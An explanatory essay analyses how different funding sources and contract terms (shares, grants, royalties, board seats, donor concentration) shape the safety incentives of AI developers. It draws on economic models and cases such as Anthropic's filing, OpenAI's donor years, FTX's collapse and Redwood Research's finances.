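# How different funding sources shape the incentives of safety-focused AI developers

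## What funders buy and how their terms can affect safety

A safety-focused AI developer is an organisation that builds or studies advanced artificial intelligence and states safety as a main purpose. Some are companies with billions of dollars in revenue, while others are nonprofit laboratories or start-ups with nothing to sell yet. All of them need money, and whoever provides it usually expects something in return, such as a profit, a customer, access to a technology, a public service, or a lower chance of disaster. Those expectations may change how carefully a developer works. Economists developed much of the relevant theory of incentives for schools, hospitals and building contractors long before anyone applied it to AI.

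Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier company, meaning its AI systems are among the most capable in the world. It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's largest need is computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $141 billion it has raised so far.

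Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the safety start-up Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report from July, the company had no revenue, did not plan to sell AI products soon, and had 33 people on its LinkedIn page. It had still raised $7 billion, a figure also given in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and most of that presumably goes on computers rather than salaries. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia has taken a substantial stake, which Safe Superintelligence expects to multiply its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

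LawZero is a nonprofit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025. Its researchers work on AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The laboratory needs money for salaries and research-scale computing, and because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, it seeks gifts and grants.

### Six sources of money

- Philanthropy is a gift or grant from a person or foundation that expects no repayment and takes no share of profit.
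- Venture capital is money from a fund that buys shares in young private companies and aims to sell them at a gain within some years, often after a stock-market listing, when the public can first buy the shares.
- A strategic corporate partner, or strategic investor, is a company that invests partly to help its own business, for example by gaining a customer or a technology.
- In a compute-for-equity deal, a chip maker or cloud company supplies computing power, or money to spend on it, in exchange for shares or for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now.
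- Government money comes as grants for research, as contracts for work that a state wants done, or as a state's purchase of shares.
- In a token sale, a developer raises money by selling tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain, which usually carry no share of profit.

A developer may use several of these funding types at once, and one deal can belong to two types. For example, Nvidia is a strategic investor in Safe Superintelligence, and its stake also brings the start-up computing power.

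### The terms of a deal

What the contract gives the funder matters more than who the funder is, and four kinds of term seem most likely to affect how a developer behaves.

A residual claim is the right to whatever profit remains after a company has paid everyone else. Shareholders have this right, but lenders and donors do not. Suppose a developer can release a model now, with a 90% chance of a very large profit and a 10% chance of a ruinous accident. The shareholders keep the whole profit if the release succeeds, and lose only what they paid for their shares if there is an accident. A lender gets the same fixed repayment however large the profit is and may get nothing after an accident, so it would probably rather wait.

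A control right is a right to decide or block something, such as a board seat, a vote or a veto. Ordinary shares combine control rights with a residual claim on profit, but a company can separate the two. In the share structure that Anthropic describes, the founders' special class of shares carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profit. Another class, held mostly by strategic partners, has a claim on profit but no vote. Funders who hold these non-voting shares can gain a great deal from faster growth but have no formal power to order it.

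A funder's horizon is the time by which it needs its result or its money back. An investor who will sell in year eight benefits from a precaution that prevents an accident in year twelve only if the next buyer can see the lower risk and pays more for the shares because of it. Buyers can check a developer's revenue, but it is much less clear that they can judge its chance of causing a disaster four years after the sale.

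The last of the four is the conditions on further funding. Investors often use staged financing, paying in rounds that each depend on progress since the last. Foundations do something similar when they renew grants. These conditions matter more when a developer has less runway, the time it can operate before its money runs out. An organisation with three years of runway can miss a target and explain why, but one with four months may have to meet the target by whatever means it has.

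*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) formally models a side effect of such conditions. When a worker divides limited attention among several tasks and pay depends on the one task the employer can measure, the worker shifts attention to that task from the others. The paper's leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The same concern helps explain why home-improvement contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. The homeowner can measure the date, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The paper proves that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work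 willingly without a bonus.

An AI developer is in a similar position to the contractor. A funder can count revenue, users and scores on capability tests, but not the accidents that were avoided. A funder who makes the next payment depend on revenue may therefore unintentionally draw effort away from safety, even if they care a good deal about it.

How strongly this happens depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. If the second task is impossible to measure, the best reward for the measured one is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task grows harder with more effort. The reward should shrink, in some cases below zero, when the tasks compete for the same hours (C₁₂ is positive),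 and grow when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). So a revenue target does little damage to safety research that also improves the product, but a lot to safety research that uses the same engineers and computers for no commercial gain. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does well to give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another. For a developer, that might mean a safety team with its own budget and no revenue target.

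Funders can also influence developers informally, outside the terms of any contract. A developer that expects to raise money again has a reason to please potential funders. It may stage a product demonstration before the next investment round, or choose research topics that a large foundation is known to like. This can happen even if the current funder asks for nothing and has no control rights. Nonprofits are susceptible too, since a laboratory that depends on two-year grants must apply for new funding at least every two years.

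### The argument and its weak points

The case for thinking that funding affects safety has four premises:

1. Safety spending costs the developer money and time.
2. Much of its benefit falls outside the developer.
3. Funders differ in how much of that outside benefit they count.
4. Funders can influence the developer's decisions.

If all four premises hold, two developers that differ only in their funders should take different amounts of care. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

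Safety spending means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a developer accepts in order to lower the chance or size of harm from AI. For a good part of this work, the net cost may be close to zero. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is closely related to training it to follow instructions, and customers prefer a model that does what they asked. A developer would still do this work if its funder cared only about profit. The premise that safety spending is a net cost only has to hold for the last and most expensive measures, such as holding back a finished model for another three months of tests while a rival releases its own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but to adopt the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry does. If that reading is right, even a company with a public benefit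 duty regards some safety measures as too expensive to take alone.

Accidents can cause external harm, meaning damage to people other than the developer and its funders, so much of the benefit of preventing them goes to outsiders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing treats catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic, and does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. The complaint is a little unfair because a securities filing exists to inform investors, but it fairly describes what shareholders, as shareholders, have reason to care about.

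Limited liability also limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a firm whose possible liabilities exceed its assets, and lists this among the reasons such a firm takes too little care. The prospect of a government bailout also weakens the incentive to take care, as do spillovers from safety research, because competitors can use a published safety technique without having paid for it. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, but the point about assets does not depend on that recommendation. Insurance may not add much to what a developer can pay. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident even "the insurance industry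 in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to pay.

Customers pay for safe models, which is the best reason to doubt that developers fail to capture the benefit of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models this as a game in which one provider rents an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each put a chatbot on their website. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the provider over its access fee, decides whether to add more safety training, and competes with the other agencies for sales. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the fine or the damage to its reputation, and the provider suffers no direct loss. An agency's cost per unit of sales is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the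 effective amount of safety data behind the chatbot, b is the size of the penalty for having too little data, and β is how quickly more data shrinks that penalty.

The provider in this model invests in safety anyway, because a safer chatbot is worth more to the agencies, so they agree to higher fees. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, since each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may still spend too little, because it pays the full cost of its own training work but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each bargains alone, so they don't make a joint offer. Tsoy finds that the provider's investment tends to rise with its bargaining power and the size of the market, and that flat subscription fees lead to more investment than fees per unit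 of text.

This objection probably holds to a large extent for ordinary failures such as bad advice or abusive language. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, where harm to outsiders is largest. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients can't respond by renegotiating an access fee, because they don't pay one. Trout similarly argues that market pressure does a fair job of controlling small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, but a poor job of controlling catastrophes that hurt bystanders.

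Philanthropists probably count more external harm than venture funds do on average, but funders vary a great deal within each group, so the type of funder is only a rough guide. A donor may be buying prestige, and a venture investor can be as afraid of human extinction as anyone. A pension fund with shares in every large company loses money when one company's accident damages the others. Even a selfish funder has some reason for caution, since a large enough catastrophe would kill them too, but a person who counts only their own life leaves out some eight billion others. Fund managers also invest other people's money under a duty to those people, and their private fears may never affect the contract's terms.

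A founder whom every investor wants to back can refuse unwelcome terms. Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a product, so its backers evidently accepted a long wait. Anthropic's founders have kept a majority of the general vote, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. No single investor could soon close such a company by withholding money. But its computing commitments are about six times its cash, so it will have to earn or raise much more, and the people who might supply that money will have views on how the company is run. A funder's influence is likely to be strongest when a company will soon run out of money and weakest just after a large round, so it can change within a year even if the contracts stay the same.

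### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the premises fit together. Suppose that a developer faces one possible accident, and that its probability falls as safety spending s rises:

p(s) = 10% × e^(−s/k), with k = $100 million.

With no safety spending the chance is 10%, and each further $100 million cuts whatever chance remains by about 63%. An accident costs the developer itself L = $5 billion and causes external harm of H = $50 billion. The funder gives external harm a weight t, where t = 0 means ignoring it and t = 1 means counting it in full. Each dollar of safety also delays the product, which costs the developer d = 0.5 dollars in lost business. Suppose finally that the developer does exactly what the funder would want. It then chooses s to minimise

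(1 + d)s + p(s)(L + tH).

The first part is the cost of safety and the second is the expected loss from an accident, as the funder counts it. At the best s, one more dollar of safety saves exactly as much as it costs:

(0.1/k) × e^(−s/k) × (L + tH) = 1 + d,

which gives s = k × ln[0.1(L + tH) / (k(1 + d))], or zero if that number is negative.

| Weight on external harm, t | Delay cost per dollar, d | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of accident | Expected external harm |
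|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $120 million | 3.0% | $1.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $190 million | 1.5% | $750 million |
| 1 | 0.5 | $360 million | 0.27% | $136 million |
| 0 | 2 | $51 million | 6.0% | $3 billion |
| 0.1 | 2 | $120 million | 3.0% | $1.5 billion |

Even a funder with no interest in outsiders wants to spend $120 million on safety, because the developer has $5 billion of its own to lose. A funder who counts harm to everyone spends three times as much and cuts the remaining risk elevenfold. Raising the delay cost from 0.5 to 2, as a tight release deadline or a short horizon might, cuts the selfish funder's spending by more than half. If that funder also counts a tenth of external harm, spending returns to $120 million, which is why two rows of the table show the same amount.

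Limited liability affects safety spending through L. If the developer were a start-up with only $1.5 billion to lose, the formula would give zero safety spending at t = 0 and d = 0.5, although the public would still stand to lose $50 billion. If a court could make the developer pay for all the harm, and the developer had the assets to do so, L would be $55 billion and the most selfish funder would want the full $360 million spent on safety. Customers can also reduce the net cost of safety. If each dollar spent on it brought back 50 cents in higher fees, the amount the selfish funder would want to spend would rise from $120 million to about $161 million.

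The size of the funder's effect in this model depends heavily on the accident curve, which no one has measured. If safety were ten times as expensive, with k = $1 billion, a developer would spend nothing at t = 0 or t = 0.1 and about $1.3 billion at t = 1. The model also assumes that the money is available, but a philanthropist who counts all external harm and can give only $30 million buys less safety than an indifferent investor with billions. It treats all safety spending as equally useful, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that a developer under pressure will spend on whatever its funder can see. It also leaves out rivals. A careful developer that slows down may increase total risk by leaving the lead to a careless one, or it may reduce total risk by publishing a technique that makes everybody's models safer. Finally, the model assumes that founders have no views of their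 own, which is its least realistic assumption, because people in this field start companies out of worry about the technology.

### Influence and selection

Developers with different funders may spend different amounts on safety because their founders already held different views. Suppose a founder who counts a tenth of external harm gets money from a foundation, while one who counts none gets it from a venture fund. The first developer spends $190 million on safety and the second $120 million. If neither funder has any influence, each developer would spend the same amount after swapping funders. An observer who attributed the $70 million gap to philanthropy would then be mistaking a selection effect, a difference between the groups that existed before the funding, for an effect of the funding.

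*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) offers an explanation of why founders would sort themselves in this way. In its model, a founder sells a product before choosing its quality, which no court can verify. Cutting corners saves money but harms the founder's reputation or conscience, and the founder values that harm at b for each unit of quality given up. The owner of an ordinary firm improves quality until the cost of one more unit, c′(q), equals b. The founder of a nonprofit can take the savings only as perquisites, such as better offices or shorter days. If a dollar of perquisites is worth only 50 cents to the founder, the condition becomes 0.5 × c′(q) = b. Because each further unit of quality costs more than the one before, the nonprofit founder chooses higher quality than the owner of an ordinary firm would.

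Buyers and donors will pay or give more to an organisation whose founder has less to gain from cheating them, so even an entirely selfish founder might choose nonprofit status. That status works as a promise only if the founder cannot later turn the organisation into an ordinary company and collect the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer also show that unrestricted donations raise quality in a nonprofit but, to a first approximation, not in an ordinary firm. The founder of a nonprofit gains less from each additional perquisite as the organisation gets richer, while a shareholder values each extra dollar of profit as much as the last. They argue that very profitable businesses will seldom be nonprofits, because the founder would be giving up too much.

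The most important result for funding is that founders with a larger b, who mind poor quality more, tend to gain more from nonprofit status and so are more likely to choose it. (This requires a technical condition, because a founder whom everybody already trusts needs the promise less.) In the model, nonprofit status therefore both raises the quality that any given founder delivers (influence) and attracts founders who would have delivered higher quality anyway (selection). A simple comparison of nonprofits with companies adds the two effects together.

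Funders also choose which developers to back. A foundation that worries about AI risk will look for developers who already share that worry, and a venture fund will look for developers who already plan to sell something. A developer's funding and behaviour may also have a common cause. For example, a founder who believes that safety research requires the largest possible models needs billions of dollars, which few philanthropists can supply, and must move fast to stay near the frontier. The decision to build large models would then explain both why the developer took investors' money and why it moves fast, even if the investors applied no pressure.

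Glaeser and Shleifer point out that quality which is too vague to write into a contract or prove in court is also hard for researchers to measure. They suggest this as a reason why some studies of hospitals had trouble finding any difference in quality between nonprofits and companies, which may look alike on everything measurable and differ on the rest. Similarly, two AI developers could easily publish the same kinds of safety test even though only one of them is willing to cancel a release over a bad result.

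A good test would start with a change in funding unrelated to the developer's attitude to safety, such as a foundation's bankruptcy or a new government rule on who may invest. The researcher would compare the affected developer with similar ones whose funding stayed the same, following all of them from well before the change. The researcher would have to measure testing time as well as safety spending, because a developer can keep its safety budget constant and still halve the time for tests before release. These measures should not rely on the developer's announcements, since a developer that hopes to please its next funder will announce what that funder likes to hear. The test also needs enough cases, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and such a change may affect only one of them in several years. Much of the firmer evidence on ownership and finance therefore comes from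 industries with thousands of comparable organisations.

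## Gifts and grants from philanthropists

Donors have no claim on a developer's profits, so a developer funded by gifts can cancel a product without costing its funders a return. This is the main reason to expect donations to free a developer to put safety first. But donors can influence the work they pay for in other ways, and very few can afford to fund a frontier model.

How a gift affects a developer's incentives depends largely on the kind of gift. An unrestricted gift, which foundations often call general support, lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission. This includes gifts of cryptocurrency, since the donor buys nothing from the developer. A restricted project grant pays for specified work, such as a study of whether models deceive their users, and the recipient needs permission to spend the money on something else. A grant with a board seat also gives the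 donor some control, because the donor's representative votes on major decisions. In venture philanthropy, a charity funds a company in return for a share of what the company later earns from the work.

Even a donor who attaches no conditions can decline to give again. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million a year and one donor supplies $4 million of it. If publishing a report that the donor dislikes would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%, the expected loss is $800,000. If ten donors gave $400,000 each and only one disliked the report, the same drop in that donor's chance of renewal would mean an expected loss of $80,000. If all ten followed the same adviser, the laboratory's position would be closer to having a single large donor, because the adviser's objection could affect every grant.

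### Long grants and the freedom to fail

Some of the best evidence on how grant terms affect research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with scientists funded mainly by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. The charity pays its scientists for five years at a time, usually renews the first appointment, and lets them change direction as they like. The agency's grants pay for a project described in advance, come up for review sooner, and are harder to renew after a failure.

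The institute picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of its terms with the effect of selection. The economists therefore drew their comparison group from winners of prestigious early-career prizes and used each scientist's record to estimate how likely the institute was to appoint them. They gave more weight to scientists who closely resembled the appointees (propensity-score weighting). They also measured how much each group changed over time and subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among the Hughes investigators (difference-in-differences), so a constant gap in productivity between the groups would not affect the estimate.

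After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more failures, which the study defines as papers with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper. Azoulay and colleagues take the failures as a sign of riskier work, since an institute that merely picked rising stars would get more highly cited papers without more failures. But the failures are somewhat weak evidence, because total output rose by about as much, so the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The Hughes investigators also moved further from their earlier subjects, which is better evidence of riskier work.

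The study does not show that philanthropic funding in itself makes researchers bolder, because the prizes that defined the comparison group also came largely from charitable foundations. The Hughes investigators had a longer horizon, more tolerance of early failure and more freedom to change course. A government agency could offer all of these terms, while a foundation that pays for one described project at a time offers none. The Hughes investigators also had more money and prestige, whose effects the study cannot fully separate from those of the other terms. The study measured results in citations, so it does not show whether an AI laboratory with the same freedom would try a bolder safety idea or a bolder way of making models more capable.

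### A charity with a financial stake

Venture philanthropy complicates the claim that donors put the mission first, because the charity can profit from decisions that hurt the people it serves. The American Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, which serves people with an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with mucus, approached a predecessor of the drug company Vertex in 1998, according to Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014). The work it funded led to Kalydeco, which in 2012 became the first approved drug to treat an underlying genetic cause of the disease. Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion* puts the foundation's payments to Vertex at $150 million. In return for taking on some of the early risk, the foundation received royalties on sales.

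In 2014 the foundation sold most of its royalty rights to the investment company Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion, 22 times what it had given Vertex. The deal covered all royalties on up to $5.8 billion of annual sales and half of the royalties above that, according to Mintz, a law firm that advised the foundation on a later sale. The foundation eventually sold the rest, bringing its total proceeds to about $4 billion.

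Kalydeco could cost $300,000 or more for a year's treatment, and a higher price meant higher royalties. Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014) quotes Paul Quinton, a researcher with the disease, who was concerned about "the possible appearance of a conflict". Critics cited in Fierce Biotech's *Is the CF Foundation's $3.3B royalty windfall good or bad for patients?* thought the foundation should have used its leverage to lower the price. Uninsured people with incomes below $150,000 could get the drug free. WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* points out that most of the cost therefore fell on insurers, and through them on anyone who pays premiums or taxes.

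Robert Beall, the foundation's president, replied that it had no power to set the price. The contract probably gave it none, but the foundation could have asked for that power in its early grants, perhaps in exchange for a smaller royalty. The stake may not have affected the price, since Vertex had its own reasons to charge a lot. Without the foundation's money, the drug might never have been developed, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) promised to spend the proceeds on further treatments and patient care.

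A charity that funded an AI developer in return for royalties would collect a share of sales, whereas a shareholder has a claim on profit. Extra spending on safety tests would cost the charity nothing as long as sales stayed the same, but a six-month delay would postpone or lose half a year's royalties. The charity might therefore support a large safety budget but object to a late release. It could reduce this conflict by selling its royalty rights early, or by asking at the outset for a veto over unsafe releases.

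### OpenAI's years on donations

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Its founders announced commitments of $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk had suggested announcing the $1 billion figure, but the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI was in a legal dispute with Musk when it published these figures. In *After I received these reassurances*, Musk says he gave $5 million a quarter and for some time paid $3 million a year in rent for the main office.

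Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, recalled "an extremely short runway of cash." OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. A pledge that the donor can stop paying is a poor basis for hiring people or ordering computers.

One donor, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), obtained a formal say in OpenAI's governance. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, in yearly payments of $10 million. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes an unrestricted grant that, unusually, came with a seat on OpenAI's board for the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve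 more through this partnership than through the money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined and argued that OpenAI was really gaining an endorsement.

The effect of the board seat is difficult to establish. According to an anonymous comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Altman had invited the funder to join without offering the seat in exchange for a grant, and it is hard to show what any single director changes. The two organisations were also already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. If OpenAI later did something Open Philanthropy approved of, the reason may have been that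 they already agreed.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that their goal would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected a nonprofit to raise. Musk, the organisation's best-known donor, was also looking for an alternative to donations. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reproduces notes of a call that September in which he discussed how to move from a nonprofit to a corporate form that was still an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company that could take investors' money. Donors influenced that change mostly because they had too little to give, and the founders believed they needed frontier-scale computing. They held that belief before the investors arrived, so it is hard to blame the investors for OpenAI's ambition to build large models.

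### The loss of FTX and the growth since

Some donors stop giving because they go bankrupt. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX collapsed that November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its latest grants had to return the money. Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, had also donated to OpenAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the $32 million as a yearly figure, though the fund gave it out in about half a year. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in all of 2022.

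FTX's collapse had nothing to do with its grantees' views on safety, so it comes close to a natural experiment that could separate the influence of funding on grantees from funders' selection of grantees who already agree with them. But the grantees were mostly research groups and individuals with no product to release early or late. Studying them could show whether a sudden loss of funding pushes people into company jobs or professionally safer topics, but would show little about how a frontier developer behaves.

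Safety philanthropy has since become much larger. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and the training of new people, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares Coefficient Giving with other grant-makers, using rough estimates that count some money twice. Its 2025 figure is higher than $351 million because it includes a wider set of grants.

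| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Five smaller funds | about $19 million | at least $30 million |

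By these estimates, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 56%, but the three largest funders together supply about 90% of the total in both years. The 2026 total, nearly $1.8 billion, is about a quarter of what Safe Superintelligence has raised and about 0.2% of Anthropic's computing commitments.

LawZero, one of the laboratories funded by philanthropists, began with nearly $30 million from a handful of donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An investor might prefer to fund an agent that customers can use rather than LawZero's goal-free AI. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million, its largest safety grant to date, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. These donations let researchers pursue ideas with no obvious buyer, but they are small compared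 with the cost of developing frontier models. The laboratories will therefore probably have to work with smaller models or depend on companies for access to the largest ones.

When a few funders provide most of the money, their taste matters a great deal. Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fast approval helps a laboratory with four months of money left, but it also makes it more likely that a good idea will be rejected because two people dislike it. Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Frontier companies later released features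 similar to his tools. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents his story as a warning about concentrated funding, but one rejected applicant is weak evidence of bad taste, and the later releases suggest that the funder may have been right.

### Redwood Research's missing income

Redwood Research is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports that the laboratory's yearly revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm both numbers but make the drop look much less alarming.

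| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Redwood's spending fell by more than three quarters in the same year, and at the end of that year it still had enough money to run for over two years at its new size. The article says that Redwood's assets dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The filings show that this drop happened in a single year, but Redwood's liabilities also shrank by $3.6 million, so its net assets fell by only $1.8 million.

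Part of the change may be due to bookkeeping. Redwood used to run Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for about 20 organisations, and Open Philanthropy made a $3 million grant for it at that time. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation general support* records a later grant of $3.2 million to Constellation as an independent centre. If Constellation's costs and grants left Redwood's accounts together, both columns would fall without anyone having lost faith in Redwood's research. The main funder did support Redwood again, as Good Ventures lists a later grant of $1.1 million, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years.

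That last grant is a better reason to worry about dependence than the empty year. It is worth about $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. An organisation that grows to that size on one donor's money will have to shrink drastically if the donor leaves after two years, and its managers will know this when they decide what to publish. Redwood was also linked to its main funder through Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board until November 2023 while working for the funder.

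### Who pays for evaluations

Funding can matter even more for organisations that test other developers' models, because their findings may embarrass a funder. The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders carried out the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appear repeatedly across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides most of the funding, which is significantly more concentrated than it would be under random allocation.

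The study could trace only disclosed funding, and counting evaluations gives a quick automated test as much weight as three months of expert work. Funders may also choose the same evaluators simply because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model. Still, the figures suggest that philanthropy supports a fairly limited outside check on a process that companies mostly run themselves.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has several sources of income. Its *Support us* page lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including developing a mathematics test for OpenAI, alongside work for the European Union's AI Office. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended $68 million for it over three years. A large grant may make it easier for such an organisation to refuse a client who wants a flattering result. But the organisation then has more to lose from offending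 the donor, so the source of the donor's money also matters.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may turn its founders, staff and the company itself into some of the largest donors in the world. Some of their donations are likely to go to AI safety, because many founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026).

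Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price in October. At the listing price a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares.

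Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% over a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. At $83, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion. At $124.50, they would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% would add roughly $42 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could double the fund's value. Employees have separately pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company matches each share given with one or three more.

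An organisation that hopes for donations from Anthropic employees has a reason to want the company's share price to rise. Even if no donor asks it to, it might hesitate to recommend a law that would slow the company's growth, or to publish a damaging evaluation just before employees can sell their shares. If thousands of employees with similar friends and views of AI each give to the groups they find sensible, groups that want to stop frontier development may receive very little. The field would then lean towards the company's position even if all the funded groups were sincere.

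The founders' pledge might make the company more careful. A founder who will give away 80% of any gain keeps only $200 million of an extra $1 billion, which reduces the temptation to cut corners, much as nonprofit status does in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The comparison is imperfect because the founders can revoke their pledges. A founder may also value the $800 million for charity as highly as their own money. That founder would want a high share price just as much as before, and the charitable purpose would make this easier to justify.

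Defenders of these gifts can point to critical work by groups with similar funding. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first but lowered its score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades show that an evaluator can criticise a company in which its donor has a stake, but not how harsh it would have been with other funding. Donors can also end their financial interest in the company by selling their shares before they give. Some evaluators might not exist without AI wealth, and losing them would hardly make Anthropic more accountable.

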